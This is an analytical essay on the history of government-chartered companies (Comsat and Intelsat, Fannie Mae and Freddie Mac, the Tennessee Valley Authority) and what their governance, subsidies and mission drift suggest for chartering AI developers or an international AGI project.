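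In summer 1960 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, told its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), that it wanted to build an international satellite network. It was working on satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky, so the network would have needed many satellites and expensive ground stations to track them. AT&T also had little reason to serve poor countries, because most overseas calls ran between the United States and Europe. The military preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations, but that technology was less developed.

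Kennedy's officials disagreed about who should own the system. The Defense Department favoured private ownership because it expected legislation to take too long. The State Department wanted a public body that could negotiate with foreign governments, and the Justice Department feared a monopoly.

Senators then had much the same argument. Robert Kerr of Oklahoma proposed leaving the system to the telephone and telegraph companies. Kennedy's bill let the public buy shares too. A small group that included Estes Kefauver wanted the government to own the system, partly because taxpayers had paid for much of the research, and filibustered to block the bill. In August 1962 the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end the filibuster, the first time it had cut one off since 1927.

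### The terms of the compromise

The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 required Comsat to help extend satellite service to the whole world as early as practicable, pay attention to poorer countries, and let users share in any savings. The company could make a profit and was not a government agency. Congress reserved the right to amend or repeal the act at any time, but unlike the charters of the two national banks, the act had no expiry date.

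The act reserved half of the stock for carriers and barred any other shareholder from owning more than 10%. The carriers elected six directors, though no carrier could vote for more than three candidates. The other shareholders elected six more. The president appointed the remaining three directors for three-year terms, with the Senate's consent.

Other public controls were stronger. The FCC regulated Comsat's rates, approved the technical design of its system and licensed its ground stations. Comsat also needed the FCC's permission to borrow money or issue more shares after the first sale, and the FCC could require it to add facilities. If the secretary of state decided that service to a particular country was in the national interest, the FCC had to start proceedings to require it. NASA launched the satellites and charged Comsat for it. In *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*,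 Levin (1965) found these controls more comprehensive than those on ordinary carriers.

Comsat was essentially a wholesaler, selling circuits to companies that dealt with the public. Ted Westfall of the carrier ITT told the COMSAT History Project, a collection of interviews about the company, that Comsat had no customer base. AT&T and the other carriers would have to divert traffic to it.

The act also gave the carriers a reason to choose cables over satellites. A telephone company could normally count an undersea cable in its rate base, the capital on which regulators let it earn a return, but Congress barred carriers from counting their voting shares in Comsat. AT&T could therefore gain more from investing in a cable than from sending the same calls by satellite. The government had to press AT&T to tell its European partners that it would prefer satellites wherever both were practicable.

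### From the share sale to global coverage

Comsat sold $200 million of shares in 1964, and investors wanted more than it offered. AT&T bought about 29% of the company. That August, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements creating Intelsat, an international organisation that would own the satellites. Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat and managed the system for all the members.

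Votes in Intelsat depended on expected use, so the United States began with 60.1%. Its share would fall as more countries joined, but never below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to persuade at least some Europeans.

Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Comsat kept closely to its mission in these years, and the government got the geostationary system it wanted, which served developing countries better than AT&T's design would have. AT&T might have connected the United States and Europe sooner, so the gain for innovation was the kind of system Comsat built, not necessarily how soon it was built.

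Comsat had a great deal of help from the government, which had paid for much of the basic research and controlled all the launch rockets. Levin also observed that policy favoured building the system faster than the expected demand for circuits justified. A private company without a public mission would have had little reason to build so quickly.

The United States had accepted from the start that its control of Intelsat would shrink. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40% and began to transfer management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff, which was completed in 1979. By the late 1990s Comsat's share of Intelsat was about a fifth.

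### Whom the presidential directors served

The president had the most influence over Comsat's board before the company had shareholders. Under the act, Kennedy appointed a group of incorporators, who served as the whole board until shareholders could elect one in 1964. Jerome Breslow, the company's corporate secretary, said in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984) that the incorporators met once or twice a month, hired the first executives, and considered whether Intelsat should be an international organisation or a series of agreements between pairs of countries. Comsat also ordered Early Bird while they were in charge.

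After that, the president appointed only three directors. The act did not say whom they represented, gave them no veto or staff of their own, and did not require them to report to the president. Levin recorded early concerns that foreign governments might hold the United States responsible for whatever Comsat did abroad, and that small investors might take the appointments as an official endorsement of the stock.

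Presidents mostly chose prominent people from business and labour. The 1975 nominees included George Meany, head of the AFL-CIO union federation, and Frederic Donner, a former head of General Motors (White House, 1975). In 1980 President Carter chose Meany's former assistant, Thomas R. Donahue, to replace him, so labour kept its seat (Carter, *Communications Satellite Corporation Nomination of Thomas R. Donahue To Be a Member*, 1980). President Reagan nominated Justin Dart, a businessman and political ally (Reagan Library, *Nomination of Justin Dart To Be a Member of the Board*, 1982). These directors could bring outside views to the board, but they were not officials carrying out a president's policy, and few knew much about satellites.

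There is little sign that the presidential directors changed any decision. Breslow, who kept the board's minutes, recalled very few contested votes. In one, John Johnson, a Comsat executive on the board, refused to support a partnership with IBM. In another, before the share sale, the head of a Chicago bank, who was one of Kennedy's incorporators, insisted that his bank handle Comsat's share transfers and narrowly won. This was the clearest case of a presidential appointee getting his way on the board, and it benefited his own bank. Comsat's managers usually settled objections before a vote, so the presidential directors may have had some private influence that the minutes don't show.

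AT&T also had three directors, and they mattered much more. Early on, AT&T helped persuade sceptical European telephone authorities that Comsat was serious. The former chairman Joseph McConnell told the COMSAT History Project (1985) that around 1970 AT&T refused to accept the outgoing chairman's plan for a new chief executive, and the board had to look for another chairman. AT&T was Comsat's largest customer and could send its calls by cable instead, so Comsat's managers had reason to keep it happy. The president had similar leverage over Comsat, but it came from the FCC, NASA and the State Department rather than from the three directors he appointed.

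The case of U.S. Steel also suggests that legal powers matter more than a board seat. In 2025 the federal government obtained a "golden share" in the company, which lets it appoint one director and veto certain decisions. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* describes how the company announced in September 2025 that it would close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, and how the Trump administration used the veto to stop the closure.

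A president could abuse a veto in the same way as the power to block a charter renewal. But Comsat's experience suggests that the public-interest directors on Jayapal's proposed boards would need real powers as well as seats on the important committees. An AI company's public director could have a small independent staff, the right to see all safety tests, and the power to delay a release until a regulator had reviewed it.

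### Conflicts of interest and decline

Comsat's main shareholders were also its main customers and competitors. From the beginning, a board committee checked that contracts with AT&T and other affiliated companies were fair to Comsat. Comsat's president, Joseph Charyk, told the COMSAT History Project that carrier directors also stayed out of discussions about exactly how Comsat should enter the domestic satellite business. These precautions covered particular decisions but could not make Comsat less dependent on AT&T.

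The carriers eventually sold their shares. ITT was among the first to sell, and because the act fixed the number of carrier directors at six, the remaining carriers had more influence than their holdings justified. Congress amended the act in 1969 to tie the number of carrier directors to the number of shares carriers held. AT&T sold its entire stake in 1973, after the FCC required it to do so as a condition of running its own domestic satellite business.

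By then Comsat was losing its role as Intelsat's manager and needed other work. Regulation limited its earnings from its monopoly, so executives also hoped for better returns in competitive businesses. The FCC made Comsat choose between building a domestic satellite system for AT&T and leading a system for everyone else. Comsat chose AT&T and took a minority stake in a separate venture with MCI and Lockheed, neither of which had money to invest. IBM and the insurer Aetna later replaced MCI and Lockheed, but the market was smaller than the partners had expected.

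Comsat then bought ERT, an environmental company, planning to combine pollution monitoring with satellite communications. It had to sell ERT's fast-growing Middle Eastern business, a recession hurt the rest, and governments did not buy the monitoring services Comsat had hoped to sell them. By the mid-1990s Comsat also controlled Denver's professional basketball and ice hockey teams, which were unrelated to its original mission.

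Intelsat faced competition from domestic and regional satellites and then from fibre-optic cables. Competition on busy routes forced it to cut prices. Because it could not charge some countries more than others, it also had to cut prices in developing countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American interest in using satellites to win over those countries.

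The ORBIT Act of March 2000 pushed Intelsat towards privatisation and removed the special limits on who could own Comsat. Lockheed Martin had bought 49% of Comsat in 1999 and bought the rest in August 2000. Intelsat became a private company the following year.

Comsat's decline was only partly a failure, since by 1969 the company had done what Congress created it to do. Later competition made its special position much harder to justify. Congress had not planned what the company should do next, so its executives looked for any business that might make money.

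### Intelsat as a model for an AGI project

Bostrom's proposed AGI company would win over foreign countries by letting them buy shares. Forethought would instead make them members of an international organisation modelled on early Intelsat, which it considers evidence that countries can jointly build a technology with great commercial and strategic value. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it gained more goodwill by sharing one, and it needed foreign cooperation for ground stations anyway.

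Intelsat also came together quickly. The interim agreements came only two years after the 1962 act, because the United States negotiated with a small group of allies and postponed the hardest questions. Forethought thinks an AGI project might need similar speed. Negotiations might be slower this time, since the Netherlands and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry and allies would therefore have more to bargain with.

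Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a tentative plan with a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract the work to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and ban frontier training outside the project. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down.

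The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need almost 15 more percentage points of the vote and the agreement of at least five other founders. This is a stronger check than Intelsat's 12.5-point rule, though it would not cover everything that affects safety.

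The largest difference is that Comsat was deploying a technology with a defined end product. Its first secretary, David Melamed, recalled to the COMSAT History Project that nobody knew early on whether satellites would be commercially viable. But everyone knew what the system was supposed to do, and anyone could check whether a telephone call got through. AGI development has no such endpoint, since Forethought's plan continues past AGI to superintelligence, and an expert committee might have to decide when the project had reached AGI.

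In Intelsat's political bargain, the United States accepted less influence later in exchange for control early on, when it would choose the type of satellite. That was a good trade, partly because engineers could hardly modify a satellite after launch. In AI, the later decisions could easily be the most important. Forethought's interim terms would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came sooner. If progress from AGI to superintelligence took less than five years, the United States would keep its majority throughout the period when the other members most needed protection. Renegotiating on a fixed, much earlier date would be safer and wouldn't require anyone to agree on what counts as AGI.

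A clear goal also made speed useful to Comsat, whereas an AGI project might need to stop when its models were working well. Forethought wants a temporary monopoly partly so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments. But the project would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and Forethought accepts that this would speed up development. This makes sense only if the members would slow down later. Intelsat's members never had to slow down, so its history is not evidence of whether an AGI project's members would.

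A monopoly on advanced AI would also be harder to keep than Intelsat's was. Intelsat had almost no competition in international satellites for over a decade, and the Soviet Union's rival system, which began in 1971, stayed small. Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones. Forethought would offer countries a share of the equity and cheap access to the project's models if they stopped frontier training, but a government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power might well refuse.

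Control within the project would be difficult too. When Congress created Comsat, no company had a commercial satellite network and the government owned the rockets. Frontier AI developers already have the models, the researchers and much of the computing power. A company that won the development contract could have the kind of leverage over the project that AT&T had over Comsat. The member governments would need enough of their own technical staff to know when to overrule the company.

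## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, between public mission and private shareholders

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a privilege more valuable than the protected market that Comsat's charter gave its shareholders. They could borrow at low interest rates because investors expected the government to rescue them in a crisis, though no law promised it would. This expectation is called an implicit guarantee, and the companies' shareholders profited from it for decades before the government rescued them in 2008. An AI developer with a federal charter might come to benefit from the same expectation.

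### From government agency to shareholder ownership

A bank that makes a thirty-year mortgage may wait decades to get all its money back. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, who can then use the money to make new loans. The companies can keep a mortgage and collect the payments, or pool it with many others and sell investors shares, called mortgage-backed securities, in the pool. If homeowners stop paying, the companies pay the investors anyway, and they charge a fee for this guarantee.

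Congress created Fannie Mae in 1938 as a government corporation and turned it over to private shareholders in 1968, which took its debts off the federal budget. Congress created Freddie Mac in 1970, and the public could buy its shares from 1989. Both companies kept federal charters that confined them to mortgages, generally below a size limit. After 1992 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set goals for how many of the mortgages they bought had to serve lower-income households and neglected areas. Until 2004 the president appointed five of the eighteen directors at each company.

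For a long time the arrangement worked well. *Federal Subsidies and the Housing GSEs*, a 2001 Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study by Lucas and Phaup, credits the companies with joining local mortgage markets into a national one. They kept buying mortgages in places with struggling economies, such as Texas in the late 1980s. Their method of pooling loans was a real innovation, but private firms copied it without any federal backing, so the companies' special status was no longer needed to show that the method worked.

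### How the implicit guarantee made money for shareholders

Every prospectus for the companies' debt stated that the government did not guarantee it, and Treasury Secretary John Snow told Congress the same thing in 2003. *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* (Passmore, 2005) lists what persuaded investors that the government would back the debt anyway, including the companies' size, housing goals, tax exemptions and Treasury line of credit.

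CBO estimated that the companies' special status reduced the interest rate on their debt by 0.41 percentage points. At that rate, a company that borrowed $500 billion to buy mortgages would save about $2 billion a year. According to *Federal Subsidies for the Housing GSEs* (Crippen 2001), competition forced the companies to pass on 0.25 points of the saving to homeowners through lower mortgage rates. The company would therefore keep 0.16 points, or $800 million a year.

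If the company instead sold the same mortgages as guaranteed securities, it would keep much less:

| On $500 billion of mortgages | Kept and financed with debt | Sold as guaranteed securities |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage from special status | 0.41 points, $2.05 billion a year | 0.30 points, $1.5 billion a year |
| Passed on to homeowners | 0.25 points, $1.25 billion a year | 0.25 points, $1.25 billion a year |
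| Kept by the company | 0.16 points, $800 million a year | 0.05 points, $250 million a year |

Homeowners gained equally whether or not the company kept their mortgages, but shareholders gained more than three times as much when it did. Keeping them was also riskier, because the company then bore interest-rate risk as well as default risk. In the 1990s both companies greatly increased their holdings. James Lockhart, their regulator from 2006, later told the commission investigating the financial crisis that nothing in their mission required portfolios totalling $1.5 trillion (Lockhart (2010), in *Testimony of James B. Lockhart*).

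CBO estimated that the two companies received a subsidy of $10.6 billion in 2000 and kept $3.9 billion of it, or about 37%. (The better-known figure of $13.6 billion includes the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to mortgage lenders.) These sums include the future savings on debt and securities that the companies added that year, plus one year's tax and regulatory exemptions, so they don't correspond exactly to the annual figures in the table. Lucas and Torregrosa (2004), in *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs*, estimated that the companies kept $6.3 billion of the subsidy in 2003.

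Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimated that the privilege was worth $122 billion to $182 billion across all the companies' business, including its expected growth. Shareholders kept $53 billion to $106 billion of this after tax, or 44% to 89% of the companies' stock market value. Passmore also thought that the companies lowered mortgage rates by about 0.07 percentage points, far less than CBO's estimate of 0.25.

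The companies countered that they received no cheque from the government and that competition forced them to pass on the whole benefit. Crippen, who directed CBO, replied that other financial firms would gladly pay for the same privileges. Fannie Mae had put the two companies' share of fixed-rate mortgages at 22.7%, but CBO calculated at least 71% after adjusting for securities the companies had guaranteed and for loans that they could not buy or that other agencies backed. CBO conceded that it had attributed none of the companies' low borrowing costs to good management, which may have made its estimate too high. Builder's *Faulty Equation* reports that housing and investment analysts also attacked Passmore's assumptions.

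The exact amount is uncertain, but even by Passmore's lowest estimate, shareholders had more than $50 billion to defend. Congress had not set the size of the subsidy, and Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, pointed out that the companies could enlarge it themselves by issuing more debt.

### Lobbying against their own regulator

In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), within HUD, to keep the two companies financially sound. The companies helped shape the law that set its powers. Fannie Mae's chief operating officer, Daniel Mudd, later wrote to its chief executive, Franklin Raines, that under the old political reality "we always won, we took no prisoners".

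The law set weak capital requirements that OFHEO could not easily change. The companies needed capital worth only 2.5% of the mortgages they held and 0.45% of the securities they guaranteed. OFHEO could not put a failing company into receivership, and it could not go to court without the Justice Department. HUD, not OFHEO, set the housing goals and approved new products.

OFHEO also did not control its own funding. The two companies paid for it through fees, but Congress had to approve its budget every year. Bank regulators did not need this approval, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Lockhart thought tight budgets in OFHEO's early years might have contributed to the accounting scandals that followed.

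Government Executive's *Pressing the Regulators* (2011) reports that the companies spent $164 million on lobbying from 1999 to 2008, and that their employees and political committees gave another $15 million to federal campaigns. Mel Martinez, a former housing secretary, recalled a "whole army of lobbyists" from both parties passing through his office. The lobbying cost about $16 million a year, less than half a percent of the subsidy the companies kept in 2000. In 2006, Freddie Mac paid $3.8 million to settle charges that it had raised campaign money illegally.

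The accounting scandals began at Freddie Mac, which had hidden about $5 billion of profits to make its earnings look steadier. It paid OFHEO a $125 million penalty in 2003. OFHEO then examined Fannie Mae and found that it had overstated its income and capital by an estimated $10.6 billion. OFHEO (2006) concluded that managers had adjusted the accounts to hit earnings targets and collect bonuses. Raines received more than $90 million between 1998 and 2003, including over $52 million that depended directly on those targets. A federal judge later dismissed shareholders' claims against Raines, finding too little evidence that he had meant to deceive them.

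Fannie Mae fought the investigation through Congress. According to OFHEO, Fannie Mae's managers told lobbyists to arrange a congressional request for an investigation of OFHEO, and to have Congress cut the agency's funding until its director was replaced. CFO (2006) reports that Senator Kit Bond, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for HUD's budget, twice asked HUD's inspector general to investigate OFHEO in 2004.

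In May 2006 Fannie Mae agreed to pay $400 million to settle with OFHEO and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The limits OFHEO imposed probably did more good than the fine. OFHEO had already made both companies hold 30% more capital than the legal minimum, and Fannie Mae now had to freeze its mortgage portfolio. Freddie Mac had settled earlier on easier terms, so Lockhart had to persuade its board to accept a similar freeze voluntarily. He believes the freezes prevented tens of billions of dollars in further losses, though he is judging his own work. OFHEO obtained the freezes only because the companies had been caught in a scandal.

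### The rescue and an eighteen-year "time out"

By the end of 2007, private competitors had largely stopped lending, and the two companies' share of new mortgages had risen to 75%, from 37% in 2006. They had very little capital to support about $5 trillion of mortgages, and house prices were falling. In August 2008 both companies reported that they met every legal capital requirement, although by Lockhart's calculation the rules let them take on risks worth a hundred times their capital. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were later misled by its capital ratio in much the same way.

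Congress finally gave the companies a stronger regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), on July 30, 2008. Thirty-eight days later, FHFA put both companies into conservatorship, meaning it took over the powers of their directors and shareholders while the companies kept operating. The Treasury promised to cover their losses. In return, it received senior preferred stock, which paid a 10% dividend before other shareholders got anything, and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing.

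Shareholders lost nearly everything, but holders of the companies' ordinary debt and mortgage-backed securities lost nothing, as the investors who ignored the prospectuses had expected. The Treasury had paid the companies $187.5 billion by 2012, and some of that money went back to it as dividends the companies could not otherwise afford. In August 2012 the Treasury and FHFA replaced the fixed dividend with a sweep of almost all the companies' profits. The companies soon became very profitable, and by 2019 they had paid the Treasury about $300 billion, none of which reduced what they owed under the original agreement. Shareholders sued, and the Supreme Court rejected most of their challenge in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). The government phased out the cash payments between 2019 and 2021, but its claim on the companies kept growing as they rebuilt their capital.

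*The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015) credits the conservatorships with keeping mortgages available during the crisis but finds that they failed to bring about reform. It also describes a conflict between preserving the companies' value and helping the wider economy. The old tension between the companies' finances and their public mission continued under government control, but officials, instead of shareholders, now had to resolve it.

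Those officials now answer closely to the president. In 2025 FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, made himself chairman of both companies. In January 2026 President Trump announced a $200 billion purchase of mortgage bonds to lower mortgage rates, and Pulte said Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would buy them. The purchases may help some homebuyers, but they enlarge the portfolios that earlier regulators had worked to restrain.

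Officials called the conservatorships a temporary "time out" in 2008 (Liberty Street Economics, 2015, *Evaluating the Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*), but they were still in force in late 2026. Trump said in June that he was still considering a public share sale (Wolak, 2026, *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*). That month he also chose Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, and analysts expected the second job to delay any sale (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). By October the administration had no plans to loosen its control soon (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). In November, *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) described the effort as having collapsed. The investor Bill Ackman, who owns a large stake, still wants Trump to release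 the companies by executive order.

### Housing goals or profits

Supporters and opponents of giving companies public duties both cite Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as evidence. Wallison (2011), a member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, blames the duties in his *Dissenting Statement*. He argues that HUD's goals pushed the companies to accept weaker loans, and that other lenders lowered their standards to compete for the same borrowers. He counts 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages, half of all mortgages in the country, and argues that there would have been no crisis without government housing policy.

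The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the goals contributed only marginally to the companies' risky purchases. In its view, the companies relaxed their standards to regain market share, satisfy investors and keep executives' pay high, and they followed rather than led Wall Street into risky lending. Among borrowers with similarly low credit scores, loans the companies had bought or guaranteed were far less likely to go bad than loans that other firms had turned into securities. This counts against Wallison's total, which treats loans of very different quality as one category.

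The commission also found that Fannie Mae's ordinary purchases were enough to meet every goal in 2003 and 2004, according to NCRC's *Federal Research*. HUD later raised the goals, and Lockhart considered the new target of about 55% a mistake and very hard to meet. Both chief executives told him that missing the goals was one of their worst fears, partly because it would anger their supporters in Congress. Robert Levin, a former Fannie Mae executive, told the commission that the goals had badly weakened the company's loans (HousingWire), although he had an obvious reason to blame HUD.

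The types of loans that failed are better evidence than what executives said afterwards. Many of the companies' losses came from Alt-A mortgages, which often required little proof of income. These loans went largely to people who earned too much to count towards the goals, so the companies probably bought most of them for profit or market share. Lockhart's own figures also suggest this. Borrowers with credit scores below 660 accounted for 18% of Fannie Mae's purchases in both 2001 and 2007, although the goals had risen.

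Profit therefore seems to explain more of the losses than the goals do, though the goals probably made the later purchases worse. Both explanations depend on the implicit guarantee, because lenders who expected to bear the losses themselves would have charged the companies much more as their risks grew, whatever the reason.

The goals also helped the companies politically by letting them present limits on their growth as an attack on homeownership. A chartered AI developer with a duty to promote American leadership in AI could make a similar argument against a safety rule that slowed it down.

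### Whether investors would expect a rescue of AI companies

Government backing for AI developers became a public controversy in November 2025, even though no charter was involved. OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, many times its revenue. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a federal "backstop" could make it easier to finance chips, then withdrew the remark within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions, but he supported loan guarantees for American chip factories. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. In early 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking Altman for assurances that OpenAI would not seek one.

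These denials offer little reassurance, since Snow's came only five years before the Treasury rescued Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Sacks made the better argument that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and others would replace any that failed. Customers can switch models fairly easily. But if investors lost confidence in the whole industry, several developers could fail together, along with the cloud companies and lenders that had financed their data centres. The government might then rescue a developer mainly to protect its creditors.

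A charter alone would probably not create an implicit guarantee. National banks have federal charters, but investors don't assume the government will repay every national bank's bonds. Jayapal's framework contains no Treasury credit line or tax exemption. Investors would pay more attention to whether hospitals, businesses and the armed forces could manage without a particular developer. A charter could still make them more confident of government support if it kept out competitors, or if Congress had approved the company by name and given it public duties.

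Some of the other proposals would more strongly suggest a government rescue. Bostrom's single AGI company could receive subsidies and help against competitors, and its shareholders around the world would lobby for its survival. Senator Sanders's fund would make the public a half-owner. A record stock market listing such as Anthropic's is safer for taxpayers, because shareholders know they can lose everything and the company doesn't have to repay them.

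A government guarantee could be worth even more to an AI developer than to Fannie Mae, because the developer's debts would otherwise be riskier. If lenders would charge a developer 9% without the guarantee and 5% with it, the guarantee would save $4 billion a year on $100 billion of debt. The developer could build more data centres and train larger models than investors would otherwise finance. In principle, it could also use the savings to delay a dangerous release without going bankrupt. But Fannie Mae's managers had similar savings and still worked to hit earnings targets, so a regulator would be unwise to count on a developer to show restraint.

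CBO suggested that the government could reduce the share of such a subsidy that goes to shareholders by charging a fee for its backing, auctioning the charter or limiting how much the company holds. A fee would be hard to set for an AI developer, since nobody knows how likely a rescue is, and charging one might convince investors that the guarantee was real. A limit on debt would be simpler. Congress could also require a developer's creditors to take losses before any public money was available, though it might change the law in a crisis.

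OFHEO's history also shows a gap in Jayapal's plan to fund an AI regulator from charter fees. OFHEO was funded by fees too, but it could not spend them without annual approval from Congress, where the companies had powerful allies. An AI regulator would need the legal authority to spend its fees directly and to update its technical standards without a new law, which took sixteen years in OFHEO's case.

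## The Tennessee Valley Authority's drift from regional development to power production

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to develop a whole river basin, but it became mainly an electricity company. This happened even though its managers, unlike Fannie Mae's, have never had shareholders to please, because the federal government owns all of the TVA.

### The 1933 mandate

During the First World War the government began building a dam and two nitrate plants at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make explosives. Senator George Norris of Nebraska wanted the government to keep and run them. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted something larger, a public corporation "possessed of the flexibility and initiative of a private enterprise", in the words quoted by the encyclopedia entry *Tennessee Valley Authority*.

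The *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933* gave the corporation the jobs of improving navigation on the Tennessee River, controlling floods, making cheaper fertiliser and keeping a nitrate plant ready for war. The act also authorised surveys and plans for the region's physical, economic and social development, a task Roosevelt assigned to TVA within weeks. These plans could guide Congress and the states, but TVA could not force anyone to follow them.

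TVA was supposed to produce electricity only as a by-product. It could sell the "surplus power" left over from its own operations, giving preference to local governments and cooperatives. Households and farms were to benefit most, and sales to industry were "a secondary purpose", useful mainly for keeping household rates low. In 1935 Congress also required TVA to run its dams primarily for navigation and flood control, and to generate electricity only as far as those purposes allowed.

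TVA was outside the cabinet departments. The president appointed three directors, with the Senate's consent, for staggered nine-year terms. They could hire staff outside the civil service, but the act banned political tests in hiring.

### Arthur Morgan against David Lilienthal

The first directors had very different ideas of what TVA was for. The chairman, Arthur Morgan, was an engineer and college president who hoped to reform the valley's whole way of life through planned towns, cooperatives and small industries. Harcourt Morgan (no relation) was an agricultural scientist who ran the University of Tennessee. David Lilienthal was a young lawyer who had regulated utilities in Wisconsin. In August 1933 they divided the work, and Lilienthal took charge of power.

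The quarrel was mostly about private electricity companies. Arthur Morgan wanted to cooperate with them and use TVA's costs to judge whether their prices were fair. Lilienthal wanted to sell TVA's electricity as widely as possible through publicly owned distributors, which meant displacing the companies. Harcourt Morgan usually voted with Lilienthal, so Arthur Morgan, the chairman, was usually outvoted.

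In 1936 Arthur Morgan tried to stop Roosevelt from reappointing Lilienthal, and he later publicly accused his colleagues of dishonesty. By early 1938 the dispute threatened the TVA, which Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* calls Roosevelt's favourite New Deal agency. Roosevelt summoned the directors to the White House, where Morgan refused to give evidence for his accusations. Roosevelt dismissed him that March. A congressional investigation largely cleared the other two directors.

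Morgan's dismissal removed the strongest supporter of social planning from the board. The following year TVA bought out its main private competitor in Tennessee. The *Tennessee Valley Authority Act*, as amended, let TVA borrow up to $46 million for that purchase. TVA now had a large territory and a duty to supply it with electricity.

### Selznick and the farm leaders

The sociologist Philip Selznick studied TVA during the Second World War and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949. TVA's leaders said they worked through local institutions to keep a distant government from imposing its plans on the valley. Selznick found that this policy also protected TVA from powerful local opponents, in exchange for major concessions.

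He called the process co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policymaking to remove a threat to its survival. Sometimes the outsiders get only titles and administrative work. At the TVA, some got real power without any formal announcement.

Harcourt Morgan had handed most of TVA's farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their county advisers. These advisers had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers. Their allies inside TVA influenced decisions well beyond fertiliser. TVA helped keep the federal Soil Conservation Service out of the valley, and stopped buying the wide strips of land around its reservoirs that it had meant to keep in public hands. The programme also worked through the white agricultural colleges and largely excluded the Black ones.

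In return, farm leaders defended TVA in Congress, which helped protect the power programme. Co-optation and the drift towards electricity were connected, since TVA gave up some of its aims for the land partly to secure its electricity business. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the same history, puts more weight on open conflict and domination among New Deal factions. Arthur Morgan's defeat fits that account well, but it doesn't explain why TVA kept yielding to farm interests after he left.

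### How electricity took over

The Second World War made electricity urgent, because aircraft needed aluminium and smelting it took enormous amounts of power. TVA had twelve dams under construction by 1942 and was the country's largest single electricity supplier by the end of the war. It also supplied the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. By the mid-1950s, federal nuclear weapons work was using roughly half of TVA's output.

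The river could not meet this demand, so TVA built large coal plants. By the mid-1950s they generated more electricity than the dams. Coal plants do nothing for navigation or flood control, so most of TVA's new investment served only one of its original purposes. The 1935 rule about dams still applied, but it covered a shrinking part of TVA's business.

President Eisenhower disliked paying for this expansion, and private utilities feared it would continue into their territory. In a 1959 compromise, Congress let TVA issue bonds for power projects without annual appropriations but barred it from expanding its service area beyond narrow limits. TVA could repay the bonds only from power revenue. Congress first set the borrowing limit at $750 million and later raised it to $30 billion.

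The 1959 law changed the incentives inside TVA. Managers of the power programme could raise money by selling more electricity, while those responsible for soil, forests and planning had to ask Congress for money every year. TVA still built some projects mainly for regional development, and one of them, the Tellico Dam, shows that a broad mission can also be used to justify bad projects. The dam would produce little power, and TVA justified it largely by promising new industry and recreation. In 1979 a federal committee found that Tellico was not worth finishing even though it was almost complete, but Congress ordered its completion.

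TVA's largest mistake was in nuclear power. Starting in 1966, it planned seventeen reactors because it assumed demand would keep growing fast. Demand slowed in the 1970s as prices rose, and between 1982 and 1984 TVA cancelled eight reactors after spending billions of dollars on them. It never finished two more, and seven operate today. By the mid-1990s its debt was close to the legal limit. TVA could recover its losses only from its customers, because it had no private shareholders who might have borne part of them.

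Congress ended appropriations for TVA's non-power work after fiscal 1999. TVA has since had to pay for flood control, navigation and land management largely out of electricity sales. It had already shrunk its fertiliser research, once among its most successful programmes, and it transferred a large recreation area to the Forest Service.

Congress created TVA partly to protect the valley's land and water, but a spill at TVA's Kingston coal plant in Tennessee badly polluted both. On December 22, 2008, the wall of an ash pond collapsed there, and more than a billion gallons of wet ash spread over about 300 acres. The cleanup cost around $1.2 billion. TVA's inspector general concluded that managers had received warnings for years and might have prevented the spill by acting on them.

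### What the valley gained

The drift did not make TVA a failure. The best evidence on its economic effects comes from *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013). Adjusting for pre-1940 differences, the paper compares TVA's 163 counties with 828 counties that would probably have been covered by similar authorities Congress considered creating in other regions in 1937 and 1945. Congress never created them, mostly because of political disputes.

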